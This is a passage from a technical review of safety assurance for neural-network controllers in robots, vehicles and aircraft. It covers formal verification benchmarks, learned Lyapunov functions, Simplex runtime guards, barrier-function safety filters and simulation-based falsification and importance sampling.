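The number of state variables alone does not determine how hard a proof is. CORA finished the proof for the quadcopter, which has 12, in half a minute, but nobody proved the spacecraft, which has four, safe for the full range of starting states. The spacecraft's simulated runs look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach proved the spacecraft safe for half the range of starting speeds.

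Frequent control decisions also make proofs harder. The controller for a cart that balances a pole makes one every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in the ten seconds that the proof has to cover. CORA completed the proof only with the range of each starting variable reduced to 40% of its original width.

The two navigation networks are the same size and differ only in training. The robust one learned from sets of states instead of single states, which cut CORA's computing time from 412 seconds to about 2 seconds. Developers can therefore make a network much easier to verify without making it more readable.

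Sasaki and colleagues also report that four tools disagreed about a pendulum controller. Three proved that the controller meets its requirement, but the fourth, immrax, found a run that violates it. The first three modelled the network as updating its command at intervals, while immrax modelled it as responding continuously. The tools therefore analysed different closed loops, and an assessor would have to find out which one describes the machine.

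All of these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, and most of the proofs cover seconds of operation from narrow ranges of starting states. In the cruise-control problem, for example, the car's starting speed is between 30 and 30.2 metres per second.

### Learning a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function shows that a system approaches its target, and this guarantee has no time limit. It is a function V of the system's state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases along every run. A barrier certificate shows instead that the system avoids unsafe states.

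*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) illustrates this with an oven. The controller sets the heater to the power at which the oven would eventually settle at the desired temperature. The gap between the actual and desired temperatures then shrinks steadily, so its size can serve as V.

For most machines under neural control, nobody can guess a suitable function, so researchers train a second network to represent V. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, do this for controllers that have already completed their training:

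1. The software draws sample states and trains V to meet the conditions at those states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region of interest, including the states between the samples, for violations.
3. The software adds any violations to the samples and trains V again.
4. The process ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

The verifier uses the structure of ReLU networks, which divide their input space into regions and are linear within each one. The lowest value of V in a region therefore occurs at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope of V is constant within each region, so the check that V falls only has to handle the curvature in the closed loop's equations. Yarbrough and colleagues' software split an ACAS Xu network into all 39,835 regions in 8 seconds, compared with 350 and 1,212 seconds for two earlier tools.

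The whole process took an average of 11 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables and a controller of two layers of six neurons, counting only successful runs. The corresponding average was 3,194 seconds for a robot arm with four state variables and a controller of four layers of 64 neurons. On the arm, two of the three competing tools reached the one-hour limit and the third stopped with an error. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst cases.

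A run that starts near the edge of the region may leave it while V is still falling, and nothing is proved outside the region. The guarantee therefore covers only starting states inside a contour of V that fits entirely within the region. Li and colleagues include this contour in the condition that the verifier checks.

Other researchers train the controller and its proof together. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains the network alongside a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which any two runs of the closed loop move closer together. In a numerical test in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the controller has to hold an iron ball at a set height, and a solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout the chosen region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz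 Neural Networks* (2026) notes that simple ranges often give useless bounds over larger regions, and it uses limits on the network's curvature to tighten them.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

An assessor who cannot read the network has to trust the software that checks it. Ladner and colleagues' competition provides some evidence about how reliable this software is. The winner of its main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. One network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, so verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation than in a closed loop.

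Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. A bug in Agate, a new tool, contributed to Agate's total of 955. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems to come second and is not on the list of errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

Rounding is another weak point. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when running it, so a result very close to a limit can change with the software used. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to supply a proof that separate software can check. This would reduce the need to trust the verifier, just as checking certificates in Lean already reduces the need to trust the language models that propose them.

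### Cameras and other road users

All these proofs start from a precise statement of what must not happen. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ingredients as basic statements about the system and a function that determines which of them are true in each state. For a tank, that function compares the level with a number. For a driving model that uses camera images, it would have to determine from the pixels whether a pedestrian is on the road. Nobody can write such a function down, and the best substitute is a trained network, which is the kind of component whose reliability is in question.

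*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, makes the same point more generally: properties that depend on meaning usually have no mathematical formula. Researchers have mostly proved a simpler property, that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the proof succeeded for only 66% when every pixel could change by up to 2 parts in 255. Another benchmark considers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The workshop report observes that real disturbances are more like rain and fog.

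One way to work around the missing specification is to replace the camera with a second network. In a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing at a steady speed, this network generates an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller then uses the image to steer. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can bound the steering command for every position and heading in a range.

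A similar benchmark bounds the perception error itself. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance, another estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances nearly agree. In both cases, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include conditions such as low sun on a wet surface.

Engineers can also assume a limit on the perception error and prove the closed loop safe for every error within it. Suppose the tank's sensor may be wrong by up to 6 centimetres. A control error of at most 10 centimetres then becomes one of at most 2 + 1.2 × 6 = 9.2 centimetres, so the tank stays safe for any sensor error within that limit. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) address uncertain state estimates in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The approach separates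 the control problem from the vision problem, but someone still has to show that the camera system stays within the limit, usually with statistical evidence.

Other road users pose a different problem, because no equation predicts what they will do next. In the cruise-control proof, the car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and then brakes with a fixed command of 2 metres per second squared. The proof does not cover harder braking or a third car cutting in. A useful proof has to assume some limit on how badly others drive, because if every physically possible movement were allowed, another driver could always cause a collision that no controller could prevent. That assumption needs evidence from real traffic.

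### A proved network or a readable program

An unreadable network with a closed-loop proof is better supported, for the claim that the proof covers, than a readable program without one. CORA's quadcopter result applies to every starting state in its range, which no amount of reading could establish. The one-line water tank program was easy to read, yet it was safe on one tank and unsafe on another.

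Defenders of readable controllers reply that people have to review proofs as well as run them. If a bound on the machine turns out to be wrong, an engineer can recalculate the three inequalities for a plain PID controller by hand. A proof about a network may consist of thousands of pieces that only software can check, and the whole proof must be rerun whenever the network is retrained. The workshop report also records the view that a model which gives correct answers for wrong reasons should count as unsafe. A proof about outputs does not resolve this objection, because it does not cover the reasons behind them.

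Readability helps less with the specification, because the assumptions about braking, pilots and starting states are the same whether the controller is a network or a program, and an assessor can review them without looking at the controller. Readability helps more outside the range the proof covers. If the proof covers starting positions up to 0.4 metres from the intended one and a quadcopter starts 0.5 metres away, the proof doesn't show what the network will do. With a short program, an engineer can at least work out the next command and judge whether it pushes the quadcopter in the right direction.

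## Independent guards that override a learned controller

A runtime guard monitors the machine and overrides the learned controller near a limit. The safety claim then rests on the guard, which is simpler than the controller. If the guard works and its assumptions hold, the machine stays safe whatever the controller does, so an assessor could accept a network that nobody can interpret or verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller provides the performance, but its commands reach the machine only while the guard's safety conditions hold.

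### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists its three parts:

- an advanced controller, which may be complex or learned and needs no guarantees
- a backup controller, which must keep the system stable and safe but may perform poorly
- a decision module, which monitors the system and switches to the backup when the advanced controller's actions become unsafe

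The decision module has to switch early enough for the backup to succeed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away has not hit anything yet, but no backup can stop it in time.

The advanced controller can be a human pilot. On F-16 fighter aircraft, Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the system's backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Some engineers hope that concentrating verification on the backup, the monitor and the switch will let them certify advanced controllers that could not meet current standards on their own.

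In the original Simplex design, the backup controller stays in control permanently after it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that lets control return to a neural network and retrains the network during operation. The safety argument still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of requiring the backup controller to be verified in advance. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

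Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, use runtime checks to guard a learned robot arm that works beside people. The guard repeats these steps up to a thousand times a second:

1. It plans to follow the learned controller's path for a moment and then brake to a stop along the same path.
2. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this plan and all the space a person could reach, allowing for sensor delay and measurement error.
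3. If the two spaces do not overlap, or if any contact would be gentle enough, the arm moves on.
4. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last stopping plan that passed the check.

If the arm starts with a safe stopping plan, it always has one, because each step either produces a new plan or uses the old one.

### The smallest change to a command

A shield checks the controller's commands and replaces unsafe ones. The program that guarded the simulated pendulum's network worked this way. A safety filter keeps the system inside a set of states proved to be safe. The simplest filter does nothing until the system reaches the edge of this set and then switches to a backup controller. Hess and colleagues warn that such a filter can switch rapidly back and forth, because the learned controller may drive the system straight back to the edge.

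A smoother filter changes the command as little as possible. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, the opposite sign from the barrier certificates described earlier. Those certificates each cover one closed loop, whereas a control barrier function shows that a suitable command is available in every safe state. The filter finds that command by solving

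minimise ½ · (u − u_learned)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where u is the command sent to the machine, u_learned is the command the learned controller proposed, and α is a positive number. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, more slowly near it and not at all at the edge itself. If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged.

Suppose a car has to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead stops dead. At speed v, with braking of a, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 400/12, or about 33 metres, ignoring any reaction delay. With a gap of d metres, the barrier function is

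h = d − v²/(2a)

Once the vehicle ahead has stopped, the gap shrinks at speed v, and the filter's condition becomes

u ≤ −a + α · a · h / v

where u is the car's acceleration. With α set to 1 per second, the filter treats two possible commands at 20 metres per second as follows. All accelerations are in metres per second squared.

| Gap | Highest permitted acceleration | Result if the controller proposes +1 | Result if it proposes −2 |
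|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| 50 m | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 40 m | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 33.3 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

An engineer can check this guard by hand without knowing anything about the learned controller. If developers want one part of the system to be readable, the guard is a good choice because the safety claim depends on it.

On a wet road that allows braking of only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 400/8, or 50 metres, to stop. The proof no longer holds, because it assumed braking of 6 metres per second squared. A switching filter that brakes only when the gap has shrunk to 33.3 metres would let the car hit the stopped vehicle at about 11.5 metres per second, or 42 kilometres an hour.

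### A filter on a full-sized truck

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, faced a similar problem on a real truck, where their filter had to keep a safe distance behind a vehicle that braked hard. The truck's controller was designed by hand, but the filter would work the same way with a learned one. When both vehicles are travelling at 16 metres per second, the paper's formula requires a gap of about 21.5 metres.

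The filter worked in simulation, but on the road it repeatedly let the truck get too close. The truck's brakes responded late, so its actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by up to about 4 metres per second squared. Alan and colleagues then added a margin to the filter's condition to allow for differences of up to 4.5 metres per second squared, and tested nine settings with three runs each.

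Five of the nine settings kept the required distance, but in normal driving they also made the truck follow 4.3 to 25 metres further back than the intended gap of 25 metres. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test results. For one of these five settings, it ensures only that the gap never falls more than 4.4 metres below the required distance.

### What a filter does to the risk calculation

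Hess and colleagues connect filters to functional safety through the four-factor risk formula introduced earlier. Suppose that a learned driving controller behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, that one in ten of these lapses leads to a critical event, that the car fails to control half of those events, and that one in five uncontrolled events causes severe harm. The risk per hour is

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.00001

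or one case of severe harm in 100,000 hours. Now add a guard that fails in only one critical event in 1,000. The third factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001, and the risk falls to one case in 50 million hours. If the accepted limit is one case in 10 million hours, the guarded car meets it.

A filter mainly reduces this third factor. Limits on speed or force can also reduce the fourth. For example, Römer and colleagues' robot may touch a hand only if the impact energy is below a set limit.

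In theory, a filter can reduce the third factor to zero, but Hess and colleagues stress that this would require complete knowledge of the disturbances and perfect measurements. If the guard's sensor misses the obstacle in one critical event in 100, the risk in the example is at least one case in 5 million hours, twice the accepted limit. The third factor must also be measured in critical events rather than average driving. If most critical events happen on wet roads, a failure rate measured mainly on dry ones will be too low.

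Developers therefore still have to use testing and analysis to identify the hazards, define the operational design domain, check the sensors, and show that the real disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. The filter can enforce only requirements expressed as limits on measurable states. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a class of similar situations, but they say how much is an open question. Certifying the safe set may take as much work as validating the learned controller directly.

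### Violations and lost performance in tests

Römer and colleagues tested their guard on a real robot arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter on robots controlled by vision-language-action models. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) tested a filter in simulation for a hazard involving both terminals of a battery. The figures for the battery robot come from a test in which the filter received positions with an error twice its safety margin.

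| Test | Measure of danger | Without guard | With guard | Task success without guard | Task success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm beside a person | Time in an unsafe state | 56% | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| Robots near moving hazards | Runs with a collision | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Battery robot with position error | Hazard rate | 26.9% | 9.4% | 44.3% | 37.5% |

All three guards made the robots much safer with little or moderate loss of task performance. But only the first eliminated violations, and we cannot claim that a robot avoids collisions if it still collides in more than a quarter of its runs. "Unsafe" in the first row covers more than contact. In the sorting task, for instance, it includes any moment when the arm was moving while it could have touched the person.

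Adding a guard can reduce performance even when the guard never intervenes. In simulated tests by Römer and colleagues, converting the learned controller's commands into the form the guard needs reduced average task success from 91% to 70%. Turning the guard on reduced it by only one more percentage point, to 69%.

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a more complete success with a deliberately undertrained driving policy. Without the filter, the policy hit the road boundaries an average of 7 to 29 times per run, depending on the scenario. With the filter, it never hit them.

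Some guards are also learned, and the evidence for these is weaker. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compared six filters on a real humanoid robot. Before further training on real data, the best two still let the robot collide in 20% of runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that a shield built on an unverified barrier function has no guarantee of correctness. If a learned guard has no proof, the assessor therefore has to justify the guard as well as the controller.

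Auto GCAS has been in service for years, although it guards human pilots rather than a learned controller. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. These are strong results for a guard with one narrow task, but they omit unnecessary activations and crashes the system failed to prevent.

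### Faulty sensors and missing fallbacks

A guard that uses the same sensor as the learned controller can fail at the same time. If a distance sensor reads 10 metres too high, the guard in the earlier example may calculate with 40 metres when the car has only 30 left. The guard then commands braking of 4 metres per second squared, although even full braking can no longer stop the car in time.

If engineers know the largest possible error, they can subtract it from every reading, though this makes the following distance longer. Subtraction does not help when a sensor is stuck or blind, so the guard needs a separate source of information for those faults. Auto GCAS uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, so a pilot's disorientation does not affect it. It would still be vulnerable to a wrong position or an error in the map.

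The guard's information can also become outdated. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a robot that a person steers remotely to operate electrical switches. The filter keeps the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from neighbouring equipment. In a simulation of a similar task, all nine attempts with the filter ended safely, compared with five of nine without it. On the real robot, the filter maps the equipment with the robot's head camera only once, before work starts. If the robot then shifts its feet, the map no longer shows where the neighbouring switch is relative to the robot, and the filter protects the wrong place.

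Another objection is that some machines have no safe fallback. A robot arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Higher speeds also make the guard's calculation harder. Hess and colleagues describe a predictive filter, which approves a command only if it can plan a way to reach a known safe state afterwards. In their example, the filter plans 1.5 seconds ahead with braking of 5 metres per second squared, so it can guarantee a stop only from speeds up to 7.5 metres per second, or 27 kilometres an hour. At 30 metres per second, it would have to plan 6 seconds ahead.

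Designers can sometimes choose a different fallback, such as Auto GCAS's climb. The backup for a car on a motorway might have to find a gap in traffic and steer to the hard shoulder, which requires much of the perception that made the learned controller hard to verify. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) raises the question of whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component.

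Collins Aerospace's example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line while taxiing. Several monitors based on conventional algorithms check the network, and the fallback is to stop the aircraft. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the demonstration stayed safe despite defects in the network. Taxiing suits this approach because the aircraft moves slowly and can stop, although the designers had to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway.

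In early flight tests, a safety pilot can be the fallback. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of planned tests in which a guarded neural network flies one aircraft near another, with a safety pilot ready to take over at any time. Some of the tests replace the network with a scripted controller so that the team can examine the guard separately.

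### Needless interventions

An overcautious guard can make a machine useless or lead its operators to switch the guard off. According to Air Combat Command, one design rule for Auto GCAS was that it should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a guard tested in 10,000 simulated scenarios with a robot arm working near a person. The guard made the arm safer but sometimes intervened when the learned controller would have finished safely. The institute judged the lost productivity acceptable.

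A larger safe set reduces needless interventions, because the controller can go further before the guard has to act. The largest possible set gives the least restrictive filter, but Hess and colleagues note that the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The kind of intervention matters as well as the number, because a series of small changes to the commands can disrupt a learned controller more than a complete stop. When Römer and colleagues guarded the block-sorting robot with a control barrier function, it completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 80% under the guard that brakes along the planned path. The barrier function pushed the arm sideways into positions that had not occurred in the controller's training, and the controller often failed to recover.

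### Learned controllers that come to rely on the guard

Developers can also use the guard during training, which prevents accidents and lets the controller learn how the guard behaves. However, the controller may become dependent on the guard and perform badly without it, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). For example, a driving controller that never crashes in training may learn to approach every obstacle at full speed and rely on the guard to brake.

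One reply is that a controller's dependence on its guard does no harm if the guard is always on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same guard, or safety filter, in training and operation, so that the controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce final performance. Learning converges to the best policy that respects the safety limits if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the controller as little as possible.

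The proof assumes a perfect guard, but real guards fail. If the controller relies on the guard, a guard failure is more likely to cause an accident, so an assessor should not count the controller's good behaviour as a second layer of protection. Developers can measure this dependence by testing the controller in simulation with the guard switched off.

### Counting the hazards that rest on the learned controller

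A guard covers only the hazards that its designers built it for. A filter that keeps a warehouse robot away from people does nothing about a badly stacked load. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose a simple way to show what remains. For every hazard that the risk assessment judged intolerable, developers ask whether some barrier works without relying on the learned controller. Such a barrier might be a mechanical limit, an independent speed restriction, an emergency stop or a separately evaluated safety filter. In industrial plants, trips and relief valves have the same role. The measure is

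coverage = critical hazards with an independent barrier ÷ all critical hazards

Suppose a warehouse robot has ten critical hazards and seven have independent barriers, so coverage is 0.7. The safety argument for the other three depends on the learned controller. If the developers retrain the controller, they may need new evidence for those three. The evidence for the other seven mainly needs review when the barriers, their sensors, their timing or the operational design domain changes.

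Yang and colleagues say that coverage does not measure the remaining risk or fitness for certification, and that a barrier is only as dependable as the sensors and signals it relies on. Coverage also gives every hazard equal weight, and a developer could raise it by splitting one well-protected hazard into several. A list of the unprotected hazards is therefore more useful to an assessor. The list is likely to include hazards that depend on interpreting a scene, such as a worker signalling the robot to stop, because a barrier against them would need its own perception network.

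## Simulation and the search for failures

When a hazard has neither an independent barrier nor a proof to cover it, the safety claim rests on tests. Tests on a real machine are slow and sometimes dangerous, so developers do much of this work in simulation. Simulation works with any controller, including a large network that steers from camera images, because it needs only the controller's commands. Developers use it in three ways:

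- They run listed scenarios, such as a car cutting in ahead of a truck, and check the outcome of each.
- They let software search for inputs that make the controller break a stated requirement, which engineers call falsification.
- They draw situations at random, as often as they occur in service, and estimate the probability of failure.

A list of scenarios is easy to audit and to rerun after retraining, but it contains only the situations its writers thought of. Real crashes can add others. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, software that looks up real crashes resembling the current traffic scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. It follows each crash through four stages: a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, reacts and collides. However, records of past crashes may not include the mistakes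 that a new kind of controller makes.

### A search guided by distance to failure

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain falsification with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. The requirement is that its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search can set the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and the software fills in the values between them. Each run receives the score

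score = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds

A negative score means that the car broke the requirement, and a small positive one means that it came close. The search repeats these steps:

1. The search algorithm proposes ten numbers for the throttle and brake.
2. The simulator runs the car with them.
3. A monitor calculates the score.
4. If the score is negative, the search stops. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the scores so far to choose its next proposal.

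Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards produced a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a score of about +0.4. Full throttle throughout produced 120.2, a score of about −0.2, which is a failure. With only a pass or fail for each run, the first run would have looked no closer to failure than one in which the car stayed parked.

The score is less useful when it changes in jumps. Some requirements for the same car concern the selected gear, which is a whole number, so large groups of inputs share one score and give the search no direction. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used language models as the search algorithm, their main model never found a violation of two of the four gear requirements.

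### What failed searches missed

Researchers have compared falsification tools in an annual competition since 2017, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. Eight tools took part, with ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. The table shows results for the speed requirement when the throttle and brake could change only every five seconds.

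| Search method | Successful runs out of 10 | Average simulations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0 | none |
| ARIsTEO, searches a faster approximate model | 0 | none |
| ATheNA, adds hints from engineers | 0 | none |
| ConBO-LS, searches for violations of several requirements together | 5 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee, searches the parts of the requirement separately | 8 | 473 |
| CRLFal, uses reinforcement learning | 10 | 31 |
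| GLLMPro, asks a language model | 10 | 1 |

The random search ran 15,000 simulations without a violation. By the 3/n rule, fewer than about one random input in 5,000 breaks the requirement. Yet a driver can break it by holding the accelerator down. Random settings almost never keep the throttle near its maximum for 20 seconds, but a driver joining a motorway might, so a failure that is very rare among test inputs can be common in service.

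Every tool in the competition can miss the same violation. One of the competition's systems is a steam condenser with a neural network controller, which has to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 near the end of a 35-second simulation. No tool found a violation in 2026, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that a tool called FReaK found one in all ten of its runs in 2025, after an average of 45 simulations. FReaK did not take part in 2026, so an assessor who saw only that year's results might have thought the controller safe.

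The tool Part-X also estimates what share of all inputs causes a failure. Its 95% upper bound on this share was zero for the condenser, in the input format where FReaK had found a failure. The bound was also zero for a requirement on the spacing of five cars, even though Part-X found failures in nine of ten runs. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these figures in depth, and an assessor should not use such a bound as a failure rate.

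A search that finds no failures shows only that one algorithm, within its search budget, found none in one simulator. Developers can strengthen this evidence by planting known faults in the controller and measuring how often the same search finds them.

A search that finds a failure is easier to check because anyone can replay the failure. Khandait and colleagues replayed most of the reported inputs with separate software and could not confirm some of them. One tool, for instance, ignores some of what happens between its sampling points. In another case, a throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and rounding in the results file made an angle just under that limit invalid.

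### Searching for crashes of a commercial truck

Researchers have mostly tested these searches on simple driving software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two of them on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. For a car 50 metres ahead in the next lane, the typical error is 2 metres along the road and about 0.2 metres sideways.

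In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never collided. Warner and colleagues then trained a reinforcement learning algorithm to choose errors that cause collisions but are as probable as possible. The algorithm caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but with much more probable errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. They attribute the other five to the planner.

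The 2,000 runs without a collision are valid evidence, but they only put an upper bound of about 1 in 670 on the collision rate in this scenario, which is weak for a manoeuvre that trucks encounter every day. The bound also depends on the error model, which draws a new random error at each moment. A misaligned sensor would err in the same direction each time, so a series of errors that is almost impossible in the model could be common on a particular truck. Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's real sensor errors. They treat the model as a specification, so the result applies to any sensor that meets it, but someone must still show that the installed sensor does.

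### Making rare crashes frequent and correcting for it

The algorithm chose the errors that produced the 94.6% collision rate, so that rate does not show how often the truck would crash in ordinary use. Importance sampling also makes dangerous events more frequent, but it corrects the result for the known increase.

Suppose that a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, that this happens in 1 drive in 10,000, and that the controller then crashes one time in ten. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000, and ordinary simulation would need a million drives to produce about ten crashes. Now change the simulator so that the vehicle ahead brakes hard in half of all drives. In 1,000 drives, about 500 include hard braking and 50 end in a crash. Each of these crashes receives the weight

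natural probability ÷ simulated probability = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated crash rate is then 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct.

The changed simulator must still produce every kind of crash, and often enough to count. In the same example, a drive without hard braking has a weight of about 2. If one such drive also ended in a crash, the estimate would jump to about 0.002, or 200 times as high. If the simulator happened to produce no such crash, the estimate would miss that danger entirely. The natural probabilities must also be right. If vehicles really brake hard in 1 drive in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate.

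In traffic, the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for many decisions by many vehicles. Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by letting most simulated vehicles drive naturally and training a network to decide when one of them should make a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic have nothing to do with a crash, so they removed these from the training data. In one test, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned nothing useful when they were left in.

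In simulated 400-metre runs on a two-lane highway, a driving model crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic and about once in 310 in altered traffic. After the altered-traffic results were weighted to correct for the changes, the two estimates of the crash rate in natural traffic agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic and about 91,000 in altered traffic. For 25-kilometre drives, it took 1.7 million runs in natural traffic and 1,800 in altered traffic.

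Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while it reacted to virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. They call the method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same answer as their model of natural traffic. That model covers road layout and moving vehicles but omits factors such as weather. The results also depend on the training procedure, since one version they tried made crashes more frequent but underestimated the true crash rate.

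### Training a controller until random tests find no failure

Statistical model checking runs a system in randomly drawn scenarios and uses the results to bound its probability of failure. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, build this check into training:

1. An evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to a neural network's weights and moves towards those that work better, trains a controller on a small set of scenarios.
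2. The software tests the controller in new random scenarios.
3. If the controller fails in any of them, the software adds those scenarios to the training set and returns to the first step.
4. If enough scenarios in a row produce no failure, the software accepts the controller.

An accepted controller is guaranteed, with 99% confidence, to fail in at most 1% of scenarios, where failing means breaking a safety rule or earning less than a stated reward. For a single controller, 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. A loop that tests one candidate after another needs more, since each candidate is another chance for a bad controller to pass by luck. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 scenarios in a row without a failure. A controller that fails 1% of the time would pass 1,000 scenarios with a probability of about 0.00004, so even 200 such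 controllers would have less than a 1% chance of producing a false pass.

They applied the method to simulated walking robots. They also ran the safety part of the check on 25 published controllers, and 19 failed. Their own controllers passed on every task, including versions with 1% random noise in the sensors and motors. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, the guaranteed reward of 12,240 was higher than the average rewards reported for the competing methods. But the method needed more computing. The humanoid task took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one, whereas the competing methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

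Curcio and colleagues write that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state, but their guarantee allows a failure in up to 1 in 100 scenarios. If each scenario stood for an hour of operation, that would be 1,000 times the failure rate that even SIL 1 allows. More computing could close this gap. A bound of 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence needs about 460,000 scenarios without a failure, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on most real machines.

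However, more computing does not make the simulator more accurate. The guarantee covers scenarios drawn from the simulator, with its physics and distribution of starting states and disturbances. Curcio and colleagues leave the transfer to real robots for future work.

### From the simulator to the road

Suppose that developers could run every real situation in the simulator as well. Every real failure would then also be a failure in simulation or be one that the simulator missed, so

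real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of situations that succeed in simulation but fail in reality

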